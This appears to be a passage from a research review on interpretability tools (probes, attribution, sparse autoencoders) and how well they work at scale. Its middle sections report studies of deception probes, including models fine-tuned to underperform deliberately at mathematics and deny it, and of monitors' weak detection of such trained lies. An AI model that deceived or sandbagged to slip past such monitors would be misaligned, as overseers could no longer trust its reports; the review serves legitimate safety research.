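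Selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was slightly more accurate, but it could learn random labels almost as well as real ones. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents grammar.

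Control tasks can also change which activations look better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The same could happen between models of different sizes. Larger models usually have longer activation vectors, which give the probe more weights and make memorising easier. Boxo and colleagues didn't train probes on random labels, so we don't know how much this affects their trend.

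The right control depends on which shortcut a probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning would help it solve a task. Activations from earlier positions helped more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. To control for this, the researchers also trained probes on labels shuffled within each position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the controls' by about 0.28 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 on Qwen 2.5 7B. A similar control for a deception probe could shuffle the labels within each topic or scenario.

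Selectivity also has a problem when used to compare different models. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on the control task's random labels depends only on the probe. To memorise a label for "dog", the probe needs activations that identify the word "dog". If larger models make words easier to identify, control-task accuracy could rise even with the same probe design.

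### Information that the model may not use

Even a highly selective probe shows only that information is present. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared probes with the models' own answers on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). On a set of true and false claims, both models answered correctly about half the time, while the probes were right 63.5% of the time on GPT-2 XL and 71.0% on GPT-J.

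So the larger model's activations contained more information about truth, but its answers were no better. This is some of the clearest evidence that probe accuracy can rise because the activations change, even when behaviour does not improve. It also suggests that the larger model made little use of this information, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a better prompt might have drawn out more correct answers. On a separate dataset of yes-or-no questions, the probes did about equally well on both models.

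In most of the disagreements between probes and models that Liu and colleagues examined, either the probe or the model was uncertain. Confident contradictions were rare on two of the three datasets, so a disagreement alone is not enough to show deception.

### Many directions for deception

If a model had one deception feature, removing its direction from the activations should leave a new probe with nothing to find. Boxo and colleagues tested this by repeating three steps:

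1. Train a linear probe on the activations.
2. Remove the probe's direction from every activation vector.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.

They could repeat this about 20 times on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model before accuracy fell to chance, and nearly 100 times on the 14-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

The larger models don't necessarily have 100 deception features, because a probe trained on limited data finds only an approximate direction, and removing it leaves part of the real one behind. If the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.3, for example, removing the probe's direction leaves √(1 − 0.3²), or about 95%, of the real one's length. A single feature could therefore take many rounds to remove, especially in a larger model, whose activation vectors have more dimensions.

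Some of the directions could also represent things that usually accompany a bad argument, such as vagueness or an unusually confident tone. A probe would learn whatever mixture of directions worked best on its training examples. If the lies in those examples were told confidently, the probe could then fail on a vague lie, even if the model represents both kinds clearly.

The experiment also can't show which directions the model uses, because Boxo and colleagues removed directions from saved activations and didn't intervene on the running model.

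### Detection rates and new kinds of deception

The best-known deception probe comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), which studied Llama 3.3 70B. According to Natarajan, Jain and colleagues' *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the researchers insert the same factual statement as the model's response under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. The probe learns to tell which instruction the model received. It isn't given the last five tokens of the statement, so it can't simply learn whether the statement is true. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces the probe using activations after layer 22.

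On a set of role-playing scenarios, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code mistakenly set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges a response by its average score over all tokens. Correcting the threshold lowered the detection rate to 73.2% but did not change how well the probe ranked the responses, so an AUROC would not have revealed the error.

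Probes usually lose more performance when they are applied to a different kind of deception. Natarajan and colleagues tested this recipe on Gemma 2 9B with ten deception datasets. Probes trained on part of each dataset reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on the rest in nine of the ten cases. The standard probe averaged only 0.689 across the datasets, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797.

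The choice of contrasting instruction pair in the training data explained about 71% of the variation in probe performance on both Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B, so the larger model's probes were just as sensitive to that choice.

Moustafa and colleagues found an even larger gap on Mistral Small, which has 24 billion parameters. The transferred probes averaged between 0.41 and 0.48, depending on the design, while probes trained within each dataset averaged 0.93. Using sparse autoencoder latents instead of raw activations made little difference. When the lie was a denial of hazardous knowledge, most of the transferred probes scored below 0.2, so they consistently ranked lies as more honest than the truth. The activations contained plenty of information about this kind of lie, but the transferred probes had learned the wrong direction for it.

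Probes also did worse on models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models with 27 billion parameters to have hidden behaviours, such as deliberately doing badly at mathematics, and to deny them. The standard probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on these models. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it could still partly separate lies from honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer worked. Their own probe, which reads the model's reply to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

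Hollinsworth and colleagues did much better on seven of the same models and one of their own. They trained on 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, and their best probe designs used activations from many layers and tokens. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, but only 0.63 for the one that does badly at mathematics. In the separate tests on agents, performance was still improving at the full training set size. At least some of the earlier failures therefore came from narrow training data and simple probes.

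Every model in these tests of trained lying had about 27 billion parameters. Nobody has yet shown that detection of trained lies improves with model size, as detection of prompted lies does.

### What the labels distinguish

A probe can also learn a property its researchers did not intend when two properties have identical labels in its training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly this can mislead. In its experiment, the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one.

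He trained a probe to read the true value using only conversations with allies. In those conversations, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the labels fit both. With rivals, the two are always opposite. On a version of Gemma 2 9B that lied to rivals every time, the probe ranked almost every case backwards at the final layer, with an AUROC of 0.006.

The first probe failed, but the information was clearly still in the activations, because a probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on them. Someone who saw only the first score might conclude that the model had hidden or erased the truth. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt states the value, it may be detecting a copy of the prompt.

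In another test, Jayabahu changed only the wording of the instructions to Llama 3.1 8B. A probe retrained for one version of the instructions scored 0.080 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained once on a different version scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both probes scored perfectly on new conversations with allies.

This is a serious problem for comparisons across model sizes, because researchers have to train a new probe for each model. The same weights won't work, since activation vectors differ in length and meaning between models. Even if two models represent truth equally clearly, their probes could score very differently because training settled on different directions. Including examples where the competing labels disagree reduces this risk, but only for the alternatives researchers have thought of.

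Because probes need labels, a rising score is also limited evidence about the rest of the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model represents 1,000 properties and a large one represents 10,000, and that researchers have labels for the same 100 in both. Average probe accuracy on those 100 could rise from 80% to 95% while the number of properties without a probe grew from 900 to 9,900.

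A probe can be accurate even as the unexplained part of a model's activations grows. Its accuracy depends only on how well it predicts the label, so it can approach 100% no matter how much else the activation contains, whereas a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error includes everything the autoencoder fails to capture. Probes are therefore suitable for monitoring one known danger, but if nobody has thought to label a behaviour, researchers need some other way to find it before they can train a probe for it.

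## Input attribution and tests on untrained networks

Input attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to a single prediction, so unlike a probe, it needs no labelled examples.

### How attribution divides up a prediction

The simplest method multiplies each input number by its gradient:

score_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

Here f is the output the researcher wants to explain, such as a model's score for "positive" on a film review. A word enters the model as a vector, so the word's attribution score is the sum over all the numbers in that vector.

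The gradient can be misleading because it only describes the effect of tiny changes. Suppose f equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets a score of zero, even though setting x to 0 would lower f from 1 to 0.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight path. The path starts at a baseline x′ that carries no information, such as a black image, and ends at the real input x:

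IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1. The scores of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Text has no obvious equivalent of a black image, so researchers must choose a baseline, and different choices can give different scores.

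SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. Let v(S) be the model's output when it sees only the words in the set S. The score of word i in a text of n words is:

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of the other words. It equals the average change from adding word i, over all possible orders of adding the words one at a time.

Take the review "not good", and suppose the model's probability of "positive" is 0.5 with no words, 0.9 for "good" alone, 0.4 for "not" alone and 0.1 for both. With two words there are only two orders, so:

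φ(good) = ½[(0.9 − 0.5) + (0.1 − 0.4)] = 0.05

φ(not) = ½[(0.4 − 0.5) + (0.1 − 0.9)] = −0.45

The scores add up to −0.40, the full change from 0.5 to 0.1. But "good" gets a slightly positive score even though adding it to "not" lowers the probability. One number per word can't show that the two words work as a phrase.

### What attribution costs

Computing exact Shapley values for an input of n words requires running the model on every subset of the words, which takes 2ⁿ runs. Six words take 64 runs and 25 words take about 34 million. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) describes the same exponential worst case for methods that score combinations of words, along with several ways around it. Most of these assume that only a few combinations matter. If K combinations matter, the complexity of one algorithm grows roughly in proportion to nK log n. Another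 method, *ProxySPEX* (2025), fits a small stand-in model to the large model's behaviour near the input and extracts the combinations from the smaller model.

Gradient methods need far fewer runs. Gradient times input takes one backward pass, and integrated gradients take one for each step along the path. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps are enough to approximate the integral to within 5%.

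*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) timed several attribution methods on film reviews with Llama 3.1 8B. Gradient times input took 0.63 seconds per review, and integrated gradients took 6.45 seconds. Value zeroing, which blanks out token representations and reruns the model, took 45.2 seconds.

An attribution method needs the same number of runs at any model size, so it takes about the same multiple of the computation needed for ordinary use. Sparse autoencoders, by contrast, seem to need larger dictionaries for larger models. Each attribution run still takes more computing resources on a larger model, which forces compromises. Huang and Chan used only 16 steps for integrated gradients, and they stored the weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama at 4-bit precision to run it on one graphics processor, so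 their attributions for that model describe a compressed copy of it.

### Testing an attribution by deleting words

Researchers usually test whether attributions are faithful by removing words. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's probability for its answer when the highest-scoring words are gone:

Comprehensiveness = p(answer | full text) − p(answer | text without the top words)

Sufficiency is the reverse test, in which the researcher keeps only the highest-scoring words and checks whether the prediction survives.

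Both tests create inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. If we delete "never", "fails" and "impress" from "Her acting never fails to impress", the model gets "Her acting to". Its confidence may drop because those words mattered or because the sentence no longer makes sense. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore treats masking as a valid test only if the model saw masked text during training. Developers don't normally train next-token prediction models on masked text.

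A softer test sets each word's vector to zero at random, with a probability that depends on the word's score. Huang and Chan found that this favours methods with high average scores, because those methods keep more words. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and gradient methods about 20, and the random scores did better on sufficiency (0.132 against about 0.087). They fixed this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. Even then, the methods generally did better than random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text.

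### The same method on several model sizes

*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) cites earlier work to support the view that gradient methods can become less effective in large transformers. But few studies apply the same attribution method and test to several sizes of one model family, and their results conflict on whether the method works better or worse in larger models.

Huang and Chan's study includes the largest models. These are their average scores over five datasets, where higher is better:

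| Method | Sufficiency, 8B | Sufficiency, 70B | Comprehensiveness, 8B | Comprehensiveness, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.427 | 0.510 | 0.779 | 0.377 |
| Attention weights | 0.493 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.416 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.595 | 0.878 | 0.372 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.601 | 0.864 | 0.366 |

We can't compare the raw scores between the two models, because the random row changes a lot even though random scores contain no information about either model. Each method's lead over random is a better measure. On sufficiency, that lead grew slightly for all three methods in the larger model. On comprehensiveness, both gradient methods went from well above random to slightly below it, while attention weights went from slightly below to slightly above.

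Much of the gradient methods' lead on the smaller model comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions, where scores exceeded 2. Without that dataset, the lead of gradient times input still shrinks, from 0.046 to 0.003. This is some evidence that gradient methods decline on one of the two tests, though the 4-bit compression could also have contributed.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) added irrelevant sentences to mathematics problems, so that it was known which sentences were necessary, and measured how many of the necessary ones received close to an equal share of the attribution. For integrated gradients, this coverage fell from 0.55 to 0.16 between the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but rose from 0.38 to 0.58 between the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models. Deleting sentences gave the same pattern. Coverage for a simpler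 method, which replaces one sentence at a time, changed little, from 0.24 to 0.26 in Llama and from 0.19 to 0.23 in Qwen. The large, opposite changes for integrated gradients probably have more to do with how the method interacts with particular models than with model size.

An earlier study covers more sizes but much smaller models. In *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME*, Heyen, Widdicombe and colleagues (2024) tested four versions of DeBERTaV3, from 22 million to 304 million parameters. They used only 100 examples per dataset because LIME requires so many runs. The largest model had the highest comprehensiveness on all three datasets, and the rise was clearest on commonsense questions, from 0.304 to 0.391. On those questions, the overlap between LIME's top words and words that people had highlighted stayed at about 0.23.

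Heyen and colleagues interpret the flat overlap as a sign that LIME doesn't match what the models do. But a model can rely on words that no person would highlight, and a faithful explanation would then differ from the human highlights. The rise in comprehensiveness is also ambiguous, because the probability a model gives its answer can fall further from 0.95 than from 0.60. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) used toy models to show that the highest and lowest possible deletion scores depend on the model, which makes comparing raw scores between models unreliable.

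In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025) measured agreement between models of different sizes instead of faithfulness. They fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on two classification tasks and compared the three words that mattered most to each model. They calculated agreement by dividing the number of words two models shared by the number of distinct words across both lists. On one task, the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models scored 0.21 with LIME and 0.57 with SHAP. Two models that share one of their three words score 0.20, and two that share two words score 0.50.

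They conclude that the models base their predictions on different words. That may be true, but the agreement depended more on the choice of method than on the choice of model pair. The averages hardly varied over three runs, but LIME could still pick different words for the same sentence each time. The agreement between two LIME runs on one model would be a useful baseline.

Nobody has measured a general decline in attribution with model size, but existing evidence doesn't rule one out. A convincing test would compare at least three sizes of one model family at the same numerical precision, with each score reported relative to random scores on the same model.

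### Limits at every size

Other problems with attribution are easier to establish, but they already exist in small models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022) examines methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each input, the method scores each input from its own function alone.

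Suppose a loan model looks only at income, and its approval probability is 0.2 at the baseline and 0.7 at the applicant's income. Any complete method must give income a score of 0.5, the difference between the two probabilities. The score is the same whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the probability, so the applicant can't tell from it whether earning more would help.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this. Without strong further assumptions about the data or the training, nobody can conclude that using these methods beats random guessing at predicting how a model from a moderately flexible class would respond to a changed input. Even for very simple models, the methods give wrong answers with significant probability. The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete and does answer the applicant's question for a small enough change in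 income.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. Suppose two inputs are strongly correlated, and retraining produces equally accurate models that rely on one or the other. A faithful ranking of the inputs has to change with the model, so no ranking can be both faithful and stable across retraining unless it leaves some pairs of inputs unranked.

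One response is to score groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that individual scores fail even for very simple functions of correlated inputs, and that group scores can succeed. In the earlier example, scoring "not good" as one phrase would avoid the misleading score for "good".

None of these results implies that attribution gets worse with scale, because a limit that already applies to a small network can't by itself explain a decline between a small model and a large one. The computation needed for exact Shapley values does grow, but with input length, so it becomes a problem as developers give models longer texts.

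### Saliency maps on random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method that explains what a trained network learned should give different results on a random one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a test for image classifiers. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, all at once, progressively through the layers, or in one layer at a time, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In a second test, they compared maps from a network trained on the true labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

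*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly depended on the weights or the labels. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network. Its maps looked convincing, but someone using them to debug a network would have learned almost nothing about it.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests and found that methods that leave the gradient unmodified pass, because their maps change when the model's weights are randomized. For integrated gradients on an Inception image model, randomizing only the last layer reduced the rank correlation between the old and new maps to about zero.

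The test's result also depends on the images. If an image shows one object on a plain background, a good map for almost any network will outline that object, so similar maps don't prove that the method ignores the network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained a separate network to recognise each. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object its network had learned to recognise, and its maps looked different on a random network, so its earlier failure was partly due to the test images.

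### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on the residual stream of each model in five conditions:

- the ordinary trained model
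- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) left in place
- the model as it was before training began
- a control in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation

Each autoencoder was trained on 100 million tokens and had 64 times as many latents as the activation vector has dimensions, with 32 active at a time. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote explanations for 100 latents from each autoencoder. It was then given text with some tokens marked, and used each explanation to judge whether the corresponding latent was active on those tokens.

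In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, explanation scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores for the two versions were also often similar. A high explanation score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

In the smallest models, the explanations scored noticeably better on the trained version than on the random ones, but this gap narrowed as the models grew. Scores rose with model size in every condition except the control, including for models that had learned nothing. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because the larger models had larger autoencoders, whose latents are more specific and easier to explain. A rise in scores across model sizes could therefore come mostly from the larger autoencoders rather than from progress in interpretability.

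Random networks may score well because text itself has a sparse structure. Any one word is rare, and a random network still gives each word a fairly consistent representation, so an autoencoder can learn latents for single words. In toy experiments, random networks preserved the sparsity of their input and sometimes seemed to increase it. On this view, the autoencoder describes the random network correctly, but the network does little.

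The standard scores missed a difference between the trained and random models' latents. In the trained model, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if they represented more abstract things, while in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues stress that they are criticising the metrics and don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They originally called the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title fits the evidence better.

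Heap and colleagues also discuss two results in which trained and random networks clearly differed. Anthropic researchers found that explanation scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, which fits the larger gap in small models. And in models trained on chess games, autoencoders found far more meaningful structure with trained weights than with random ones. Heap and colleagues argue that chess is different because a useful concept such as a knight fork needn't be rare or tied to one symbol. Random controls may therefore be most necessary for language, where single words are already easy for an autoencoder to find.

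### Explanations as statistical estimates

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues propose making such controls routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

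They suggest treating an explanation as an estimate, like the result of a clinical trial. The researcher should state which questions about the model the explanation is supposed to answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. The researcher should then report the uncertainty and test the result against an alternative, such as a random network with the same architecture. If the method runs on B random networks, the p-value is:

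p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, of which seven match or beat the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08.

Méloux and colleagues trained probes on BERT, an older language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 random versions of the model. For parts of speech, only the probes on the middle layers beat those on the random versions.

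They also repeated an experiment that used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations. In Pythia-160M, the token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and the activations after random layers still explained about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones, but much of what the probe found was already present in the token embeddings.

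The trained layers may still contain information about sentiment or grammar. Much of that information is already in the words and survives random processing, so the relevant measure is how much training adds. This test checks that by randomising the model rather than the labels, which Hewitt and Liang's control tasks randomise.

A comparison across model sizes should also subtract the score on a randomly initialized version of each model. In a hypothetical example, a method scores 0.80 on a small model and 0.90 on a large one, while the randomly initialized versions score 0.60 and 0.85. The raw score rises, but the part due to training falls from 0.20 to 0.05. The work on neurons that recur across models included untrained networks, but most comparisons across model sizes in other areas didn't.

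Larger models also make chance findings more likely. If a researcher tests 1,000 neurons for a link with some property and accepts anything with p below 0.05, about 50 will pass even if no link exists. With a million neurons, about 50,000 will. Standard corrections for multiple tests solve this version of the problem. Méloux and colleagues are more worried about cases where several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as can happen with circuits, because more data won't show which one is right. They argue that the risk of a false explanation in these cases grows with the number of possible explanations. If so, the risk should grow with model size, but their experiments cover only small models.

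Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the fixes for these failures so far, including random baselines and limits on a probe's complexity, are themselves statistical controls. This is their answer to the possible objection that better methods will be enough without a new statistical framework. The computation required isn't a strong objection either, since some controls, such as shuffling labels or rotating the activations at random, take a single run of the model or less, and 20 random versions are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Méloux and colleagues admit that beating a random network shows only that training made a difference, not that the explanation is correct.

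## Whether the tools help with practical tasks

Most of the evidence so far measures how well a tool describes a model. Judging whether returns on effort are diminishing requires evidence from tasks that someone can describe without mentioning interpretability. Researchers have tested sparse autoencoders on such tasks more than any other tool, because so much of the field's effort went into them.

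### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an attempt to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe that uses only a few latents should pick up the relevant concepts, while a probe on all the activations can more easily learn quirks of its training data.

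The probes' training set contained 4,046 prompts, both harmful and harmless. Some of the harmful prompts had jailbreaks added, and others had the request changed to something harmless, such as asking only how many words the text contained. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless rewordings that were not in the training set.

An ordinary linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes on a single autoencoder latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents did nearly perfectly on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

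The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions. On familiar prompts, its AUROC was only 0.002 lower than that of a probe trained on the original activations, but on unfamiliar prompts it was 0.048 lower. The autoencoder therefore failed to reconstruct some information that was useful for this task, mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

The plain probe was almost perfect, so an autoencoder could at best tie with it. The experiment shows that this task doesn't require a dictionary, but a harder task might have left more room for improvement. It is also unclear why the autoencoder failed. Harmful intent may not break down into a few simple concepts, or the dictionary may lack some of the right ones. The second explanation is quite possible, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that most designs missed over 90% of the known features in synthetic data.

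The autoencoders did help expose a flaw in the training data, a benefit the scores don't measure. In an early version of the data, a latent for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, and doing so probably improved the plain probe too.

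### A test on 113 datasets

A single task could have been a bad fit for the tools. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 binary classification datasets, including one on whether a headline ran on the front page. They used Gemma 2 9B for their main results and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, all trained on raw activations.

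They measured what sparse autoencoders add to a toolkit that already contains the baselines. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without:

Benefit = test score of the best pick with autoencoders − test score of the best pick without them

Adding an autoencoder probe to the available methods can reduce test performance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probe scores 0.91 on validation data and the best baseline scores 0.90, but their test scores are 0.87 and 0.89. Choosing the method with the higher validation score then lowers the test score by 0.02.

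With plenty of clean data, this procedure picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers then tried conditions where interpretable latents might help more, with as few as two training examples, very uneven classes, or up to half the labels flipped at random. For flipped labels, they compared two single probes because the validation data was corrupted too. On average, the autoencoders gave no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

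They also did worse when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. One latent, described as responding to mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 at detecting the phrase in English. On French translations its AUROC was 0.64, and it was not active on the French phrase at all, so its description was accurate but too broad.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes that read every token in a prompt, instead of only the last one. Kantamneni and colleagues could reproduce an advantage like this, but much of it depended on the baseline:

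| Autoencoder probe | Baseline | Datasets where the autoencoder won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Best of both | Best of both | 8.7% |

The stronger baseline in the last row learns which tokens to read. For activations x_t, it computes:

Score = Σ_t softmax_t(x_t · q) × (x_t · v)

The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v measures the property at that token. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes a pattern in which promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once the researchers had worked hard enough on the baseline.

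A smaller result bears more directly on diminishing returns. Increasing dictionary size from 16,000 latents to a million made little difference to probe performance, although larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better. Reconstruction can therefore keep improving with little benefit on the task.

Second, the team compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. This is about the closest anyone has come to measuring how much a single tool improves with further research. However, the comparison covers only one layer of Gemma 2 2B and one dictionary size. The researchers also acknowledge that even a perfect dictionary might help only a little with probing.

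### Steering

A dictionary might still be useful for steering, which means altering a model's activations as it runs so that the output contains more or less of some concept. One way to do this is to add a latent's direction to the activations. On the steering benchmark *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025), however, simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal. When they used labelled data to choose the latents and decide what each one represents, sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's reference result for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. So at least some of the poor result came from choosing the wrong latents or mislabelling them, when the dictionaries contained better ones.

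The opposite happened with probes, where extra work on the baselines removed the autoencoders' lead. The result of a comparison depends partly on which side gets more work. But the method in the rebuttal uses labels, and one of the main attractions of a dictionary is that it doesn't need them. If the same labels could be used for fine-tuning, coming close to fine-tuning's performance is not much of a reason to train a dictionary first.

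### The case that the investment has failed

Some critics think these results are part of a much longer record of failure. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott criticize mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model through its neurons, features and circuits. They argue that its returns have been "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade of work and millions of dollars.

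Part of their argument is conceptual. A current model's weights take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph of explanation. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a much simpler model should have been able to do the same job. Any readable explanation must therefore leave out many unusual cases, and those are often the dangerous ones. They compare this to meteorology, where forecasters don't track individual molecules.

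This is a strong objection to the hope of certifying a whole model as safe by reading it, but a weaker one to explaining a single behaviour. For example, one paragraph can more or less explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, though not how the whole model works.

The rest of the argument is a list of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed people:

- Images that strongly activate a neuron often turned out to be strange and hard to interpret.
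- Some saliency maps barely changed when researchers randomised the network.
- A neuron in BERT seemed to have a clear meaning on one dataset and a different one on another.
- The Chinchilla study took months and gave only a partial explanation.
- Sparse autoencoders lost to a simple probe on harmful intent.

Each of these problems is real, but the list is selective. The saliency methods that leave the gradient unmodified passed the randomisation test. The months spent on Chinchilla are also a poor guide to how long an explanation takes now, since a trained person can get the overall picture from a good attribution graph in an hour or two.

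Returns can also be low without diminishing, as they would be if interpretability had produced almost nothing in both 2015 and 2025. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't estimate costs or benefits year by year, so their evidence can't show whether the field has slowed down, never produced much, or only recently developed tools good enough to use.

As an alternative, they propose representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change a model. This is also done after training, so they are arguing against breaking models down into small parts but are fairly optimistic about other post-hoc methods.

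Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind ran the harmful-intent experiment, accepts part of the criticism. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, calls the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability "probably dead". But Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda as saying that helping with systems that come before superintelligence would be enough to justify the investment.

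Companies are still interested in interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons. This is evidence of what OpenAI hopes to get from the research, but not of any measured benefit.

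### Two laboratories change direction

Google DeepMind's team had already moved work away from sparse autoencoders in March 2025. Smith and colleagues said that their own result would not have been enough to justify the move. They based it on that result together with other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing knowledge, and on the small number of convincing successes. They kept autoencoders as one tool among several.

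In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team would instead choose problems that matter for safety, try the simplest methods first, and measure progress on concrete tasks.

The post cites both new opportunities and disappointing results as reasons. Newer models show behaviours worth studying, such as recognising when someone is testing them, and researchers have better ways to train a model with a known hidden goal. But the team says that ambitious work, including its own, made less progress than it had hoped, and that dictionaries leave an error that "shows no signs of going away". It also says that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act over many steps and reason at length.

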